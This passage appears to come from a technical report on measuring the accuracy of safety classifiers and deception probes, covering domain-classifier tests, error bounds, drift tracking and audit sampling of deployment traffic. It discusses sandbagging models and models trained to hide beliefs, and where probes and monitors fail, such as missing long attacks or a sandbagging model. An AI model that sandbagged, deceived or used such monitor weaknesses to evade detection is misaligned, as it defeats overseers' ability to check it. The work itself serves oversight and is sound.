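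The specialised probes did about as well as the general ones. Their scores were raised for the broadly sandbagging model on two tasks, but not on reasoning problems where it also underperformed, and they missed the other sandbagging model. Two sandbagging models are too few to show much about how often either kind of probe would work.

### Changing the source or changing the topic

A developer with limited time may have to choose between collecting the monitored model's own replies and covering the right topics. Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained detectors on other datasets, including MASK, a set of 1,000 prompts that pressure a model to lie, and tested them on DolusChat. The MASK-trained detector for the 8-billion-parameter Llama flagged about half of the truthful replies at 99% recall, a loss of accuracy similar to that from changing the author. For Alibaba's Qwen models, the false-alarm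 rate exceeded 30% at 90% recall. But MASK differs from DolusChat in format as well as topic, so these figures don't isolate the effect of topic.

Cooney and colleagues came closer to separating the two causes. They prompted ordinary models to hide a belief about the user's gender, as the trained models do. The Apollo probe was near chance even on these prompted lies, so the change in the kind of lie was enough to make it fail. The Did-You-Lie probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on them, so its weaker results on the trained models probably came from the training. Neither change is always more harmful to a probe's accuracy than the other.

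*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. Replacing web text with the monitored model's own reasoning modestly raised the chance-adjusted score, from 0.244 to 0.274. Switching to different conversational training data had a larger effect.

The wording of the instruction can also matter a lot. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the choice of instructions for honest and dishonest examples accounted for 70.6% of the variation in probe performance. Their best general probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while matching a probe to each type of deception improved it by 0.108. They chose the matched probes after seeing the results, so a developer who has to choose in advance may gain less. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception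 concern them and train a separate probe for each.

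## Comparing synthetic and deployment data without labels

Soon after launching a classifier or starting a shadow deployment, an operator has plenty of real inputs but no labels for them. People can read only a small share of these inputs, but a program can compare far more of them with the synthetic data. The comparison shows whether and how the texts differ. The operator can also use it to estimate accuracy, but only by making assumptions that the unlabelled data can't confirm.

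### Training a model to tell the datasets apart

One way to compare two sets of text is to train a second classifier, a "domain classifier", to tell them apart. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure in five steps:

1. Take equal numbers of synthetic and deployment texts and label each with its origin, 0 for synthetic and 1 for deployment.
2. Shuffle the texts and split them into a training part and a held-out part.
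3. Train a classifier to predict each text's origin.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out part.
5. Calculate how often chance alone would produce an accuracy that high.

The operator already knows which dataset each text came from, so nobody has to label the texts. If the two datasets have the same distribution, the domain classifier's accuracy on $n$ held-out texts is 50% on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1/(4n)}$. With 1,000 held-out texts, the standard deviation is 1.6 points, so an accuracy above about 52.6% is significant at the 5% level. Many researchers report AUROC instead of accuracy, where a value of 0.5 means that the classifier separates the datasets no better than chance.

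The test can work with little data. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared conference papers on different subjects, a small neural network detected the difference in every trial using only 138 to 394 held-out papers. It falsely detected a difference between papers on the same subject in 0.2% of trials.

Machine-written text is often very easy to separate from human text. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 paraphrase a set of texts, then trained classifiers to tell the paraphrases from the originals. A bag-of-words classifier had an AUROC of 0.762, and a small network based on GPT-2 had 0.990. Words such as "remarkable" and "moreover" were much more common in GPT-4's versions. Since a paraphrase keeps the content of the original, most of the difference must have been in style. The gap between the two scores also shows that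 a weak domain classifier can fail to detect much of the difference.

The test can also pick up differences that don't matter. Zhao and colleagues divided one blogger's posts at random and found that their network could still tell the groups apart slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.52 using five excerpts from each post and 0.586 using 25. Excerpts from one post probably ended up in both the training part and the held-out part, so the network could rely on the post's topic. An operator can avoid this overlap by keeping all the messages from one conversation in the same part. Running the test first on two random halves of the deployment data also shows what score to expect when there is no real difference.

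### What a high or low score leaves open

A score clearly above chance shows that the datasets differ, but not that the student is less accurate on deployment traffic. If the teacher ended every synthetic message with a full stop and real users never did, the domain classifier would have an AUROC of 1, but a student that ignores punctuation would lose no accuracy. The AUROC of McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probes fell fairly little on test sets whose word use differed greatly from that in the training messages.

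Operators should therefore expect a high score for almost any synthetic dataset. They will learn more from reading the deployment texts that the domain classifier rates most likely to come from deployment. If these texts stand out for their typos and missing capitals, the difference may be harmless. If many are pasted contracts or messages in Portuguese, the synthetic data probably lacks that kind of input, and operators can use the teacher to generate some.

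The student's scores are a more direct guide to false alarms. When nearly all deployment traffic is harmless, the operator can compare the student's scores on that traffic with its scores on the harmless synthetic examples. If a much larger share of the traffic scores above the threshold, the student will raise more false alarms than its synthetic test suggested, whatever the cause of the difference.

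Lago and colleagues criticise similarity measures that treat a dataset as a whole and ignore how a model learns from individual examples. They instead track the probability that a model gives to each example's correct label during training. This measure is more relevant to classifiers, but it needs labels for the real texts.

A score near 0.5 doesn't prove that the student is safe to use either. The domain classifier isn't given labels for whether a text is harmful, so it can't detect a change in the correct labels. When Anthropic narrowed its definition of a harmful biology question, the correct label for many messages changed from harmful to harmless, though their text stayed the same. A two-sample test on those messages would have found no difference.

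The test can also miss a rare kind of input. Suppose 1 in 1,000 deployment messages is a kind of attack that the synthetic data lacks, and the rest match the synthetic data perfectly. A domain classifier that recognised every such attack would be only 50.05% accurate. The operator would need about six million held-out texts for an 80% chance of detecting this difference, by Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for the test's power. If the true accuracy were 52%, the chance of detection would be 35% with 1,000 held-out texts and 99% with 10,000. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes that the test loses power because it measures accuracy on only part of the sample and counts each answer only as right or wrong.

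### A bound with one unknown term

The best-known theory of this problem connects the difference between datasets to the student's error. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for any classifier $h$ in a family $H$ of possible classifiers,

$$\epsilon_T(h) \leq \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

Here $S$ is the source of the training data, in this case the teacher, and $T$ is the target, the deployment traffic. $\epsilon_S$ and $\epsilon_T$ are the error rates on each. The divergence $d$ is twice the largest change, between $S$ and $T$, in how often any two classifiers from the family disagree. The last term is the best joint error, the lowest total that one classifier can achieve on both:

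$$\lambda = \min_{h' \in H}\left[\epsilon_S(h') + \epsilon_T(h')\right]$$

The proof compares $h$ with the classifier $h^*$ that has this lowest total. On deployment traffic, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate there is at most $\frac{1}{2}d$ higher than on synthetic data. On synthetic data, they disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most $\epsilon_S(h) + \epsilon_S(h^*)$. Adding these up gives the bound.

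The developer can measure the first term on held-out synthetic data and roughly estimate the second from unlabelled texts with a domain classifier. If the domain classifier's average error rate is $e$, Ben-David and colleagues show that half of a closely related divergence is $1-2e$. For most families of classifiers, the divergence in the bound is at least as large. If the domain classifier is 95% accurate, the second term is therefore at least 0.9. For a student with 2% error on synthetic data, the bound on deployment error is then at least 92%, before adding $\lambda$. A bound this high is nearly useless, but it doesn't mean that the student will do badly.

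Calculating the bound from a sample adds a term for sampling error. Even for simple classifiers, such as linear ones with about 100 features, this term alone is about 1.8 at 95% confidence with 10,000 texts from each dataset. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is more useful for seeing what can go wrong than for guaranteeing a maximum error rate.

Unlabelled data isn't enough to estimate $\lambda$, because $\lambda$ depends on the correct labels of deployment texts. Suppose the teacher's texts match real traffic exactly, but the teacher mislabels 10% of them. No classifier can agree with both the teacher's label and the correct one on those texts, so $\lambda$ is 10%. A student that copies the teacher perfectly has no error on synthetic data, and the divergence is zero, yet the student is wrong on 10% of deployment traffic. Ben-David and colleagues expect $\lambda$ to be small in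 cases such as adapting a spam filter to a new user, because people mostly agree on what spam is. A teacher and a safety team may agree much less about what is harmful.

The bound also covers only the overall error rate, which hardly changes if a student misses every case of a rare class. The bounds this theory can provide are far too loose for a useful guarantee about recall.

### Why ordinary models do better than the worst case

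*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* examines what happens when synthetic data doesn't cover real data. It assumes that each input has the same correct label in both datasets, which rules out mistakes by the teacher. If the synthetic data covers all of the real data without making any part of it too rare, a student trained on enough synthetic examples will also do well on real ones. If part of the real data is left uncovered, a sufficiently flexible classifier can be nearly perfect on synthetic data and as wrong as possible on that part. This can happen even when the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far on average the inputs in one dataset would have to move to match those in the other, is extremely small.

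In a simple simulation, the researchers gradually moved the synthetic data away from the real data. When they moved it across the boundary between two classes, one class disappeared from the training set and the error on real data jumped almost to that of random guessing. At one point during this move, some training runs still had the lowest possible error while others did no better than chance. When they moved the data along the boundary instead, both classes stayed in the training set and typical runs did much better than chance. A domain classifier would have separated the synthetic and real data more easily after either move, but only the first move reduced the typical student to nearly random guessing.

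The researchers also ran a larger test on 10,400 photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear. A model wrote a caption for each photograph, and four image generators used the captions to produce 32,200 synthetic pictures with nearly the same content. Many of these looked like photographs, but a neural network could still tell real from synthetic almost perfectly. The classifiers that the researchers deliberately trained to fail had an error of up to 0.5% on synthetic pictures and 99.25% on real ones.

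They then trained 90 ordinary networks of widely different designs only on synthetic pictures. Networks that made fewer errors on synthetic pictures also tended to make fewer on real ones. For the generator with the strongest relationship, synthetic error accounted for 92% of the variation in real error between networks.

One likely reason is that an ordinary network's output changes gradually as its input changes. The researchers prove that if neither the classifier's score nor the true odds of each class can change too fast, correct answers on synthetic examples extend to real inputs nearby. The extra error on real data is then at most the share of real inputs that lie too far from any correctly classified synthetic example. An operator can't calculate this share, because it depends on the true odds, but the result helps explain why a classifier needn't fail when synthetic and real data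 are separable.

The correlation is encouraging for choosing between models, but it doesn't show how high the real error will be. The 90 networks ranged from simple to sophisticated designs, so they probably differed a lot in quality, which makes a strong correlation easier to get. A developer usually chooses between a few models of similar quality, and the synthetic ranking may be much less reliable for those.

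The mathematical warning applies to text because it doesn't depend on what the inputs represent. Near-perfect separation also occurs with text, judging by GPT-4's paraphrases. There is less reason to expect the correlation to hold for text, because each synthetic picture was a copy of a real one, whereas a teacher that writes harmful requests usually has few real ones to copy and may also mislabel what it writes. For Ilin and colleagues' guard model, scores on synthetic and real tests moved in opposite directions as the synthetic training data grew.

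### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Some methods estimate the student's accuracy on deployment traffic without any labels from that traffic. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this is impossible without assumptions about how the data has shifted, even with perfect knowledge of the synthetic data and the distribution of real inputs.

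A simple example shows why. Suppose half of a synthetic test set is harmful, and the student flags half of the set, with 80% precision and 80% recall. In deployment it flags only 26% of messages. Suppose also that the operator knows nothing else about each message. Two explanations fit the drop equally well:

| Assumption | True base rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: flagged and unflagged messages are as likely to be harmful as before | 35.6% | 80% | 58% |
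| Label shift: the student flags the same share of each class as before | 10% | 31% | 80% |

An operator who picks the wrong assumption could believe that most flags are correct when most are false alarms.

Garg and colleagues propose a method called average thresholded confidence. It starts with labelled data from the original source, here the held-out synthetic examples. The developer finds a confidence level $t$ such that the share of examples below it equals the student's error rate. The estimated error on deployment traffic is then the share of deployment inputs below the same level:

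$$P_S(\text{confidence} < t) = \epsilon_S, \qquad \hat{\epsilon}_T = P_T(\text{confidence} < t)$$

For example, if the student is wrong on 5% of synthetic examples and its confidence is below 0.82 on 5% of synthetic examples, $t$ is 0.82. If 12% of deployment inputs fall below 0.82, the estimated error is 12%. The estimate is accurate as long as the share of inputs below $t$ still equals the share the student gets wrong when the data changes, even if they aren't the same inputs.

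On Amazon product reviews, the estimates were off by an average of 1.6 percentage points. They were off by 7.1 points on CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic online comments, which is a task closer to AI oversight. The other methods tested there were off by at least 10.8 points. The method did worse on images when the new data contained subtypes absent from training, such as a new breed within a familiar class. On four datasets of this kind, even the better version of the method had average errors of 6.6 to 18.3 points.

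Even an estimation error of 1.6 percentage points is too large for rare classes. The earlier classifier made 1,009 errors in 100,000 messages (999 false alarms and ten misses), but an estimate that is off by 1.6 points is off by 1,600 messages.

Distilled classifiers are also likely to break the assumption behind the method. In the TikTok experiments, students trained on an LLM's labels made a larger share of their mistakes with high confidence than students trained on human labels did, and the confidence for such mistakes stays above $t$. The Gemini probes that averaged over a whole prompt gave long attacks about the same scores as harmless prompts, so they would also have missed those attacks with high confidence. If the teacher labelled the synthetic test set, $\epsilon_S$ measures the student's disagreement with the teacher, so the estimate leaves out the teacher's own mistakes.

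Garg and colleagues describe a related failure in a simplified model with one informative and one misleading feature. The method overestimates accuracy if the informative feature no longer takes its most extreme values in new data. Something similar could happen if real users' harmful requests were less blatant than those the teacher generated.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Agreement between several models gives another estimate of accuracy on the new data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) measures how often each pair in a group of neural networks agrees on the original data and on the new data. If plotting one agreement rate against the other for every pair gives a straight line, the networks' accuracies tend to fall on almost the same line. The developer can find this line without labels and use it to convert accuracy on the original data into an estimate for the new data.

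Suppose one pair of students agrees on 96% of synthetic examples and 84% of deployment inputs, and another pair agrees on 90% and 75%. The line through these points has a slope of 1.5 and predicts 82.5% accuracy in deployment for a student with 95% accuracy on synthetic data. A real estimate would use many pairs, and the developer could check whether they fall on a line. The paper reports that the pattern held across many networks and benchmarks but doesn't claim it always holds.

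This method is less reliable for distilled classifiers because students of the same teacher share its mistakes. Suppose two students both copy the teacher's errors on 10% of deployment traffic, and each makes its own random errors on 4% of the rest. Each student is wrong 13.6% of the time, but they disagree on only 6.9% of inputs. Garg and colleagues tested a simpler method that estimates two models' error by how often they disagree. Its estimates were off by 17.9 points on Amazon reviews and 16.7 points on CivilComments, even though the datasets had human labels.

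Recent studies of language models have tested related ideas, though not these two methods on distilled classifiers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) covers 36 combinations of model and dataset. It uses unlabelled prompts to learn how often a model would repeat an answer, and treats this as the model's confidence in that answer. A model that makes the same mistake every time would still get a high confidence score.

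*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) gives a similar warning about language models that label text. It compares a model's stated confidence with four rates of agreement: with its own answer when asked again, with its answer under a different task design, with one human annotator, and with the human majority. A close match between confidence and one of these rates does not show that the label is correct.

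Disagreement is still useful for finding inputs that people should check. *FORUM* (2026) tested models that locate an object in a picture from a description. A confident model was right 85.0% of the time when the others agreed with it, but only 33.3% of the time when they disagreed. This task is very different from text classification, though. An operator who tries this with text should use students trained by different teachers, because those students are less likely to make the same mistakes.

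### Tracking changes after launch

The traffic will also change after launch as new users arrive, people find new uses for the system, and attackers learn what it blocks. To detect this drift, an operator can compare each week's traffic with traffic from earlier in the deployment. Earlier traffic is a better reference than the synthetic data because a domain classifier could probably tell synthetic text from real text even if nothing had changed since launch.

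Simple properties of the inputs, such as length, language and the application they come from, are easy to track and interpret. If a probe does badly on long prompts, a growing share of long prompts is a warning even if the number of flags stays the same. A weekly two-sample test can also detect changes the operator didn't think to measure. Operators who use activation probes must also recheck them whenever the monitored model changes, because the same text will then produce different activations.

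The distribution of the student's scores can show a change before the flag rate does, for instance when many harmless messages start to score just below the threshold. Because each message has a single score, the operator can compare two weeks of scores with a standard test such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

The flag rate is the easiest measure to follow, but its normal variation depends on traffic volume. At a rate of 0.05%, a service with a million messages a day averages 500 flags a day, with a standard deviation of about 22 if messages are independent. A service with 20,000 messages a day averages ten, and chance alone would produce 16 or more about one day in 20. Real counts vary more because one user may send many similar messages, so operators should set alarm levels from past variation.

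A change in the flag rate also has several possible explanations. Suppose 100 of the million daily messages are harmful and the classifier normally catches 90 of them. If it stopped catching any, the number of flagged messages would fall from 500 to 410 a day, a clear drop. But the number would fall by the same amount if those 90 harmful messages stopped arriving, or if false alarms fell by 90. And if attackers found a new method that the classifier always missed, they could send another 100 harmful messages a day without changing the number flagged.

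Tracking many measures also produces false alarms. An operator who checks 50 measures every day at the 5% significance level will get two or three alarms a day even if nothing has changed. Using a 0.1% level cuts this to about one every 20 days, but small changes then take longer to detect. When an alarm persists, people need to label a fresh sample of traffic to find out whether the classifier's errors have changed too.

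## Measuring errors with a small labelled sample of deployment traffic

People who label about a thousand exchanges (each a user's message and the model's answer) can measure a classifier's false alarms quite well, but they usually can't tell how many cases of a rare class it misses. For example, a service might handle 1,000,000 exchanges in a month, of which its classifier flags 5,000. Reviewers could then read random samples of 300 flagged exchanges and 1,000 unflagged ones.

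### What 1,300 reviews reveal

The reviewers judge 60 of the 300 sampled flagged exchanges to be true cases, so precision is about 20%, with a 95% interval of 16% to 25%. Across all 5,000 flags, the classifier therefore caught about 1,000 true cases, with a 95% interval of 800 to 1,250.

They find no true cases among the 1,000 unflagged exchanges, but there could still be many among the 994,000 that nobody read. If a share $p$ of unflagged exchanges were true cases, a random sample of $n$ would contain none with probability $(1-p)^n$. That probability is 5% when

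$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 1,000 reviews the limit is 0.3%, so the classifier may have missed up to about 3,000 true cases. Recall could then be anywhere from 25% (1,000 out of 4,000) to 100%.

Lawyers who search large collections of documents have the same problem, and they call the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant "elusion". *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* describes how early work in the field focused heavily on samples of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. For the imaginary service, two points would be 19,900 exchanges, about 20 times the number of true cases it caught. Even if reviewers found no true cases in a sample of 2,399 unflagged exchanges, the service could still have missed up to about 1,250, and recall could be as low as 45%.

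The operator learns much more about false alarms than about missed cases. About 4,000 of the 5,000 flags were false. The number of harmless exchanges is about 999,000 if the classifier missed no cases and 996,000 if it missed 3,000, so the false positive rate is about 0.4% either way. With only 300 reviews, the operator gets an interval of 0.38% to 0.42%.

An operator can also put an upper bound on the false positive rate before launch by running the classifier on harmless exchanges from real traffic. These are easy to find because almost all exchanges are harmless. If the classifier flags none of 3,000, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is at most 0.1%. Testing recall the same way requires harmful exchanges. If the classifier caught all of 30 randomly drawn ones, its miss rate would be at most about 10%, with the same confidence, but at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 someone would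 have to read about 30,000 exchanges to find them.

### Sampling by score

Reviewers can find more misses by concentrating on exchanges that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged exchanges are in this group and the other 975,000 scored much lower. With the same 1,000 reviews, reviewers could read 600 exchanges from the higher group and 400 from the lower one.

Suppose they find 12 true cases in the sample from the higher group and none in the sample from the lower. The 12 are 2% of their sample, so the higher group contains about 400 misses. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged exchanges would have had a 67% chance of including none of them. Recall is therefore probably no more than about 71%, and a lower threshold would catch more true cases.

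The worst case is worse than before, however, because only 400 reviews cover the lower group, which could contain up to 7,300 misses. To bring that limit down to 100, reviewers would have to read

$$n \approx \frac{3 \times 975{,}000}{100} = 29{,}250$$

low-scoring exchanges and find no true cases. At a minute each, that is almost 490 hours of work. The score can't shorten it, because the classifier gave these misses the same low scores as harmless exchanges.

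To combine the groups, the operator weights each reviewed item by the number of exchanges it represents. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested this on a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages in a central bank's records of talks with firms. The researchers sorted the paragraphs into ten groups by score and sampled 60 from each. The average recall estimate was 0.95 with either random or grouped sampling, but grouping reduced the spread of the estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. Wages probably come up much more often in those records than dangerous requests do in chatbot traffic, so the gain may not carry over.

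Score-based sampling can also do worse than random sampling. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) estimated the overall error rates of six classifiers. For one that reads handwritten digits, random sampling would have needed about nine times as many labels to match the precision of score-based sampling combined with grouping. But for a classifier of breast tumours, score-based sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling, because the scores were a poor guide to where the errors were. With grouping added, random sampling would have needed 1.65 times as many labels to match its precision. The scores of a distilled student that is often confidently wrong would also be a poor guide to its errors.

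Pinterest samples content every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. It draws each item with a probability proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). A small constant added to the score gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection. Sampling this way raised the share of violations in the samples by a factor of 6 to 11.

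In their simulation, weighting by the score made the confidence interval 46% narrower than weighting by views alone. Weighting by the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times wider than weighting by the score itself, because a few items then had very large weights. The imaginary audit has the same weakness, since one true case found among the 400 low-scoring exchanges would have represented about 2,400 misses.

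### Checking test results against the flag rate

An operator can check whether a classifier's test results are possible in deployment without labelling anything. The flag rate $q$ depends on the base rate $\pi$, recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$, through $q = \pi R + (1-\pi)F$. Solving for the base rate gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

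$$\pi = \frac{q - F}{R - F}$$

Suppose the classifier had a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% on synthetic data. The flag rate in the audit was 0.5%, so

$$\pi = \frac{0.005 - 0.01}{0.95 - 0.01} \approx -0.5\%$$

A base rate can't be negative, so the test figures can't both hold in deployment. At a false positive rate of 1%, the classifier would have flagged about 10,000 harmless exchanges, but it flagged only 5,000 exchanges in total. For a rare class, the false positive rate must be the wrong figure.

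Chance could explain the mismatch if the test was small. If the 1% came from 5 flags on 500 harmless examples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%, which includes rates low enough to remove the mismatch. If it came from 50 flags on 5,000 examples, the interval is about 0.7% to 1.3%, and chance is no longer a good explanation.

A positive result doesn't confirm the test figures either. With the audited false positive rate of 0.4%, a recall of 95% implies a base rate of 0.11% and a recall of 25% implies 0.41%, and both are possible. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the formula requires unbiased estimates of the test's accuracy in the application at hand, which synthetic data may not provide.

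Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend the idea to any number of classes and use the result to correct the classifier. The developer first measures, on labelled source data, how often the classifier gives each label to members of each class. These rates form a matrix $C$. If $\mu_{\hat y}$ lists the share of deployment traffic that receives each label, the true class shares $\mu_y$ follow from

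$$\mu_{\hat y} = C\,\mu_y, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mu_y = C^{-1}\mu_{\hat y}$$

With two classes, this is the Rogan–Gladen formula. The developer then retrains the classifier, weighting each example by its class's share in deployment divided by its share in training. If half the synthetic training examples were harmful but only 0.1% of traffic is, harmful examples get a weight of 0.002 and harmless ones 1.998. A classifier trained with these weights will flag much less traffic, so an operator who considers misses worse than false alarms will need to adjust the weights again.

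The correction assumes pure label shift, and it needs examples of every class and a classifier whose matrix $C$ has an inverse. Lipton and colleagues think label shift is a reasonable assumption in medical diagnosis. It is much less plausible for a distilled classifier, because the harmful requests a teacher model writes probably differ from those real users write. A negative estimate of the base rate suggests that the assumption has failed.

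### Combining human labels with a model's predictions

People can't read 29,250 exchanges every month, so an operator may want an LLM judge to label most of them, as Pinterest's system does. But even rare mistakes by the judge matter when true cases are rarer still. If the judge wrongly marked 0.1% of the low-scoring exchanges as true cases, it would mark about 29 of the 29,250, and the operator would estimate 975 misses that didn't exist.

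Prediction-powered inference corrects such mistakes with a smaller set of human labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with a model's average prediction on $N$ unlabelled items, then subtract its average error on $n$ labelled ones:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) \; - \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(X_i) - Y_i\right)$$

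Here $f$ is the prediction, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and $Y$ is the human label. The 95% interval is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the model's errors and $\sigma^2_f$ the variance of its predictions. The method works with any model, however inaccurate, but the labelled items must come from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones.

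Suppose people label 10,000 random exchanges from the imaginary service, and the classifier's flags serve as the predictions. The sample contains 10 true cases that the classifier flagged, 5 that it missed and 40 false alarms. The classifier's average error is $(40-5)/10{,}000$, or 0.35%. Subtracting this from the flag rate of 0.5% gives a base rate of 0.15%, or about 1,500 true cases in the month. The classifier caught about 1,000 of them, so its recall is about 67%.

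The interval for the base rate is 0.15% plus or minus 0.13 percentage points. Using only the human labels, which include 15 true cases in 10,000, gives the same estimate with a margin of 0.08 points, because the classifier's false alarms added more noise than its correct flags removed. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by multiplying the predictions by a number $\lambda$ chosen to suit their quality. In this example the best $\lambda$ is about 0.2, which makes the interval about 7% narrower than with human labels alone. A judge that made only 5 false alarms and 2 misses on the same 10,000 exchanges would cut the margin to about 0.05 points even without $\lambda$.

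These intervals rely on a normal approximation, which is poor when a sample contains few true cases. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) tested a common type of interval for accuracy on test sets of 50 items, and every serious failure occurred on a dataset with classes of unequal size. Exact binomial intervals are safer when reviewers find few true cases.

A more elaborate method uses the model to select which item people should label next. In *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026), the model updates its predictions after each label, and the estimator gives more weight to corrections from items that were less likely to be selected. This method gave narrower intervals than an earlier adaptive method in most tests on eight datasets, but adapting sometimes gave worse results than simpler methods such as random sampling.

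### Which correction to trust

Each correction assumes that something stays the same between the labelled data and current traffic:

| Method | What must stay the same | What could break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-powered inference | The model's average error | Reusing labels from a month with a different base rate |
| Rogan–Gladen formula | Recall and false positive rate | Measuring both on synthetic examples |
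| Label-shift correction | The kinds of text in each class | A teacher that writes differently from real users |

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) simulated a judge whose error rates stayed fixed while the share of correct answers changed between the labelled set and the test set. This change biased prediction-powered inference but not the Rogan–Gladen estimate. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that when both sets come from the same distribution, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate in large samples. Prediction-powered inference, ideally with a tuned $\lambda$, is therefore the better choice for an operator who can label a fresh random sample.

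Human labels alone may still be better than either. Lee and colleagues tested seven LLM judges on people's preferences between chatbot answers. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have a lower variance than one from the same number of human labels alone. Rare classes require an even more accurate judge. By their formula, if 0.1% of items are harmful, a judge would have to be right about 99.9% of the time on both harmful and harmless items.

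A weak judge also makes the Rogan–Gladen estimate unstable, because the formula divides by $R - F$, known as Youden's J. If recall is 25% and the false positive rate is near zero, this division multiplies any error in the numerator by about four. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting J with its interval.

Fiedler also warns against using one set of judge error rates to compare two models. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for answers from one model and 0.38 for answers from another. In the case study, assuming the same error rates for both models led to the wrong one being favoured with high confidence. An operator comparing an old classifier with its replacement should check the judge separately on the exchanges each classifier flags.

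### When reviewers disagree or miss cases

All these methods treat human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that reviewers either agree or settle their differences by a fixed procedure. This is a strong assumption for sensitive conversations, since even the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers often disagreed.

In the imaginary audit, suppose two reviewers both call 45 of the 300 flagged exchanges true cases and disagree about another 30. Precision is 15% if the operator counts only the agreed cases and 25% if the operator also counts the disputed ones. The earlier figure of 20% would result from counting half of the disputed cases as true. An operator should report this range along with the sampling error, because reading more exchanges won't narrow the range.

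Reviewers' mistakes have a larger effect on the estimate of misses. If reviewers overlook a fifth of the true cases they read, finding none in a sample of 1,000 unflagged exchanges is consistent with up to about 3,700 misses instead of 3,000. With little extra work, a second reviewer can check every item the first marks as a true case and remove most of those marked wrongly. To find cases the first reviewer overlooked, someone must also reread some of the items marked harmless.

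Pinterest validates its LLM labels against the majority vote of three people. Dobi and colleagues report that this majority differs measurably from a single person's review, so an operator who switches from one reviewer to three may see the measured error rates change even though the classifier hasn't.

### Planting test cases

When true cases are rare, an operator can write some, send them through the live service from test accounts and count how many the classifier flags. If it flags 90 of 100, recall on cases of that kind is between about 83% and 94%. This takes far fewer labels than a random audit because the operator already knows the correct labels for the planted cases.

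Recall measured on planted cases applies to real traffic only if those cases resemble real harmful requests. Suppose half of real harmful requests look like the planted cases, and the classifier catches 90% of those but only 20% of the rest. Its true recall is then 55%, not the 90% measured on the planted cases. If the teacher model that generated the training data also generates the planted cases, the check is little more than another synthetic test. Past incidents are more realistic, but the operator knows about many of them because a classifier flagged them, so they underrepresent the kinds of requests it misses.

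Benchmarks of constructed cases have the same limitation. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tests monitors on examples of misbehaviour and harmless behaviour in question answering, coding and reasoning. *PreAct-Bench* combines the miss rate on its constructed cases with an assumed base rate of 8% to estimate precision in use. None of the monitors it evaluated reached 70% precision while missing at most 25% of cases. Even a monitor that just met both limits would have a false positive rate of about 2.8%, so at a base rate of 0.1% its precision would be under 3%.

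Planted cases are better suited to checking that the system works at all. They can show that the service cuts off long messages before the classifier reads them, or that the classifier isn't running on some accounts. A planted case sent from a feedback contractor's account could have shown Anthropic that its blocking classifiers were off for that account. Planting known cases in the reviewers' queue also gives an estimate of how many true cases the reviewers miss.

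### Fixing the acceptance rule in advance

An operator who sees the results before choosing the limits can always find limits that the classifier meets. The rule should therefore state the acceptable errors and the sample sizes before anyone starts reviewing. For the imaginary service, it might look like this:

| Measure | Limit, at 95% confidence | Evidence needed to pass | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
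| False positive rate | At most 0.5% | 300 reviewed flags | Pass, with an upper limit of 0.42% |
| Misses just below the threshold | At most 200 of 20,000 | No more than 1 true case in 600 reviews | Fail, with 12 found |
| Misses among low-scoring exchanges | At most 100 of 975,000 | No true cases in 29,250 reviews | Undecided after 400 reviews |

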